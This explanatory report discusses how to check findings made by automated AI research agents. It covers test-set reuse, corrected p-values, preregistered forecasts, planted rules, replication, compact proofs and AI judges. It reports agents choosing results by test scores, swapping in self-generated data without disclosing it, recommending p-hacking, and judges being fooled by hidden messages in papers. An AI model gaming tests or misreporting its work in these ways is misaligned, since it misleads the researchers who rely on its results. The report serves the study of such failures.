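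Dwork and colleagues gave a second guarantee, based on how much the analyst learns from the held-out data. If everything the analyst learns fits into k bits, it can lead to at most 2^k different outcomes, so chance can inflate the result no more than it could if the analyst chose from 2^k candidates fixed in advance. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits. The vote takes 1,000 bits, one for each decision to reverse a candidate or leave it alone, which is why it can overfit so badly.

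Reuse has done less damage to machine-learning benchmarks than theory allows, perhaps because successful training strategies can be described briefly. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), studies with new test sets have found that most improvements on old benchmarks carry over, despite years of reuse. The paper tests this explanation on eight datasets with research agents based on Claude. One agent develops a training strategy using feedback from a validation set, and another tries to reproduce the result from a short description. If the second agent does as well, the description must contain everything the strategy needed from the validation set, so little of the result can come from chance. The argument covers choices such as a learning rate or an architecture, but not thousands of separate constants tuned to the test score.

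### Statistical errors by automated researchers

Automated researchers make this problem worse because they can try many more analyses than people. Some are built to reuse their test data. The research loop in *MAGNET* (2026) uses one evaluation set to find a model's errors, choose the next model and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the risk and recommends keeping a separate set for the final result. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study could reuse their test data too.

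Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system sets of five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores. Before the change, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top experiment 82 percent of the time and never the bottom one. Afterwards, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49 percent of the time. For the other system, Agent Laboratory, that figure rose from 1 to 10 percent. Both systems were therefore using test scores to choose what to report, so the scores they report will tend to be too high.

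Newer models still have the problem. Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. Four frontier agents reported a significant effect between 54 and 98 percent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 percent and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88 percent. Such rates can arise without dishonesty. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once would produce at least one significant result 60 percent of the time.

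The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen the tests after seeing the data. In another dataset, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis on data where that analysis was significant.

Human pressure adds to this. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps companies compare two versions of a product on random groups of users. In some sessions, it recommended p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the result looks significant. For example, it suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days.

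Gunsilius and colleagues correct for an agent's selection by rerunning the agent, which would be impossible with a human researcher who remembers the first attempt. They draw many small random samples from the data and apply the agent's original analysis to each. They then start the agent afresh on the samples and count how often it chooses that analysis again. If u is the reported p-value, the corrected one is

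u·a / (u·a + (1 − u)·b)

where a is how often the agent chooses the analysis on samples where the p-value is u or lower, and b is how often it does so on the others. Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.01 and chooses the same analysis on 40 percent of the favourable samples but only 2 percent of the others. The corrected value is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.0198), or 0.17, which is no longer significant.

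The correction lowered the rate of false findings to 5.1 percent on the simulated programme and 5.9 percent on the altered data from real studies, close to the intended 5 percent. It needed up to 640 reruns for each simulated analysis. In 19 of 99 cases, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so there was nothing to estimate. The method also assumes that the agent selects much the same way on small samples as on the full data, and that no person rewrites the instructions after seeing a result.

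### Forecasts recorded before the experiment

A team can write down its predictor's forecasts and fix the scoring rule before running the experiments, because nobody can overfit to results that do not exist yet. Li and Liu did most of this with their forecast of Marin's large run. The record has to include every forecast. If a team registers 1,000 forecasts and publishes only the one that came true, it is still selecting its finding after seeing the results.

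The experiments also have to be new. Researchers in other fields preregister a study by publishing their plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this offers little protection when the data come from a language model that is already available, because a researcher can privately try many analyses in an afternoon and register the one that works. The paper proposes registering an analysis for the next language model, which nobody can have tried yet. Training runs allow a similar test, since a month-long run is hard to try out before registering a plan for it.

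New runs are expensive, so it matters which ones a team chooses. Most tell it little about whether an opaque predictor has found something that a readable law lacks, because the two make nearly the same forecast. Suppose the errors of both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the result lands exactly on the network's forecast. The evidence then favors the network over the law by a factor of

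exp(gap² / (2 × 0.02²))

where the gap is the difference between their forecasts. A gap of 0.005 gives a factor of 1.03, which is almost worthless. A gap of 0.08 gives a factor of about 3,000. It would take 256 runs with the smaller gap to provide as much evidence as one with the larger.

These runs should be interventions, in which the team changes only the disputed setting. In a log of past runs, settings often change together. If engineers used strong weight decay mainly with Lion and on well-tuned models, a predictor could attribute the benefit of tuning to weight decay. Running the same configuration with weak and strong weight decay separates the two effects.

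Runs chosen for disagreement will make the network look less accurate than it is on ordinary runs, because the largest disagreements often occur where the network is wrong, as with its learning rates for models above a billion parameters. A team therefore also needs some randomly chosen runs to estimate everyday accuracy. Even a perfect record covers only the kinds of run that the team could afford.

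### Planting a pattern to see whether a method finds it

With real experiments, nobody knows the true pattern, so it is hard to tell a discovery from a mistake. In a simulation, researchers write the rule themselves and can check a finding against it. Huang and colleagues took this approach with the altered worlds they built for scientific formulas.

Luo and colleagues planted a rule in strings of coloured shapes. For instance, a string belonged to the "accept" class only if it contained exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol was red. They flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels at random, so even someone who knew the rule could score only about 80 or 70 percent on a large test set. Any score far above that limit had to come from an error.

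Of 20 runs with The AI Scientist v2, three reported 100 percent accuracy and another reported 97.48 percent. In these runs the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, but it had not used the test labels. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the replacement. On a real dataset with no known limit, a reader might have taken those scores for a breakthrough.

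A laboratory could test a method for finding interactions between settings in the same way. It could generate losses from the Chinchilla law, add an interaction of 0.03 between optimizer and weight decay, and add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.006, as in the sweep that Zhao and colleagues measured. Estimating the interaction takes four runs, one for each combination of two optimizers and two weight decay values, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.012. An effect of 0.03 is then 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so a search over hundreds of possible interactions could easily fail to distinguish it from false ones that arise by chance. Running each combination four times would put the effect 5 standard deviations from zero.

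If a method misses a planted interaction of 0.03, its failure to find one that size in real logs is no evidence that they contain none. Finding the planted rule shows only that the method can recover rules of that kind under the simulated noise. It doesn't show that the real logs contain such a rule, or that the method would recognise one of a different form. The test is least useful for findings that have no readable form, because people tend to plant rules that they can write down.

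### Replication with separate data

A pattern might depend on one fit, one dataset or one laboratory's habits. Researchers can check whether it depends on the fit by refitting the predictor from another random start, which takes only computing time. To check whether it depends on the dataset or the laboratory, they need runs from elsewhere, such as the DataDecide runs that Li and Liu used to test NCPL.

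Automated research makes replication more urgent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) concludes that agents working on long AI research tasks do not consistently repeat their strongest performances, so one excellent run may be weak evidence about the method behind it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) includes a broader check. It takes agents selected for their scores on one benchmark and tests them on four others, covering areas such as weather forecasting and machine-learning competitions.

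Agreement between predictors is weak evidence if they learned from the same data. Suppose ten predictors make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the ten reduces the error variance only to 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82 of its original value, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent predictors. If they all learned from the Marin logs, they could all wrongly generalize a pattern specific to Marin's experiments. Language models from different companies have a similar problem because they were trained on many of the same papers.

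The most convincing replication would therefore fit a new predictor to another laboratory's runs, made with different code and text. The laboratories could then compare its forecasts for new interventions with the original predictor's. Few organisations could afford this for large models, and those that could may not want to share their logs.

### Proving how well a network performs

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including the cases that statistical checks always leave untested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers. Each receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. A computer can also check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives a true average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

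Checking everything becomes impossible as networks grow, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of how the network works. They found that the network gives larger numbers more attention, with the weight multiplying by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies whatever it attends to. A proof can use this description, but it has to assume the worst about everything the description leaves out. The result is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

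| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Divide the network into parts and check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern to avoid checking combinations of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

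Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, but a better understanding of the network improves this trade-off. The last two proofs take about the same computation, but the cruder one assumes the worst about two parts of the network separately, even when the two worst cases cannot happen together. For some kinds of proof, the guarantee was also stronger for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these proofs as a way to grade explanations, because accuracy allows a strong guarantee and simplicity allows a short proof.

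The approach does not yet work for large networks because small unexplained errors add up. If 100 unrelated errors each lie between −0.1 and 0.1, they mostly cancel, and their total is usually no larger than about 1. But a proof has to allow for all of them being as large as possible in the same direction, which gives a total of 10. In one attempt by Gross and colleagues, allowing for the worst case made the possible error so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing, although the actual error was small.

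ARC, which funded the work, considers proofs of this kind unworkable for large networks. A proof would have to show that the leftover parts have no harmful structure, and it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often. This is partly why ARC prefers estimates that it can revise when someone points out a pattern.

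Proof is also more limited for a predictor such as NCPL, because mathematics can determine which of four numbers is largest, but only an experiment can determine the loss of a real training run. A proof could show that, within a stated range of settings, NCPL's forecasts of loss never rise as the amount of data increases, but it could not show that the forecasts are right.

### AI systems as judges

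AI systems could help with many of these checks, for instance by reading logs too long for anyone to read. In debate, two systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model chooses between them. This is meant to let the judge recognise a flaw that an opponent points out, even if the judge could not have found it alone. In prover-verifier training, a stronger model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to check them. The training sometimes rewards the stronger model for getting a wrong solution accepted, which gives the weaker model practice with persuasive mistakes.

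A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four methodological flaws in projects by automated researchers, half of which contained the flaw in question. Its verdicts were 51 percent accurate when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74 percent accurate when it also saw the logs and code.

Even in the better result, the model raised many false alarms. It detected 78 percent of the flaws but also reported a flaw in 30 percent of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a particular flaw, it would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The warnings could still help a person decide where to look first. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by hand, so natural ones may be harder or easier to detect.

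A judge can also accept a bad argument made entirely of true statements. Suppose a debater defends NCPL by citing its score of 0.79 on unseen runs in the test by Zhao and colleagues. The score is accurate, but the debater doesn't mention that the training data included other runs from the same sweeps. An opponent could win by pointing this out if it had the logs, noticed the overlap and could explain to the judge why it matters. If both debaters missed it, the judge would have no reason to doubt the argument. Some judges are even easier to fool. Luo and colleagues cite reports that researchers have hidden messages in their papers to get better reviews from AI systems, with considerable success.

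The risk grows when a judge's score becomes the target of training. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) uses a single language model to score open-ended discoveries, and its developers want those scores to guide agents that improve their own research methods. They plan to compare the model's scores with those of human experts and a second AI judge. Until then, higher scores could reflect either better discoveries or reports that suit the judge. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the forecaster did worse than guessing after they trained another model against it without new experiments.

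Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. AI assistance can help people evaluate the research itself, but he calls it an open question how much. He finds it hard to imagine such help enabling ordinary online workers to evaluate new work in string theory. He is more optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods than about conceptual work, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Forecasts of training runs are the kind of research that people can check, because an experiment can eventually show whether an evaluation was wrong.

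### When a pattern will stop holding

Held-out tests, recorded forecasts and replications support a finding only under conditions like those tested. Nobody could have told from NCPL's good record on small models that it would recommend learning rates that are too high for larger ones. More results on small models would not have shown the model size at which this problem starts, even to an AI judge that read all of them.

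Knowing how a network works can let people predict failures that random tests would miss. In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the copying step is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, so the networks are likely to make mistakes when all four numbers are that small. Such inputs make up only about 0.01 percent of the total, and a random test of 1,000 inputs would usually contain none. Someone who knew only the test results would therefore expect almost perfect accuracy on a list of small numbers. Nobody has a comparable account of how NCPL works, so its users can find out where its patterns stop holding only by running experiments there.
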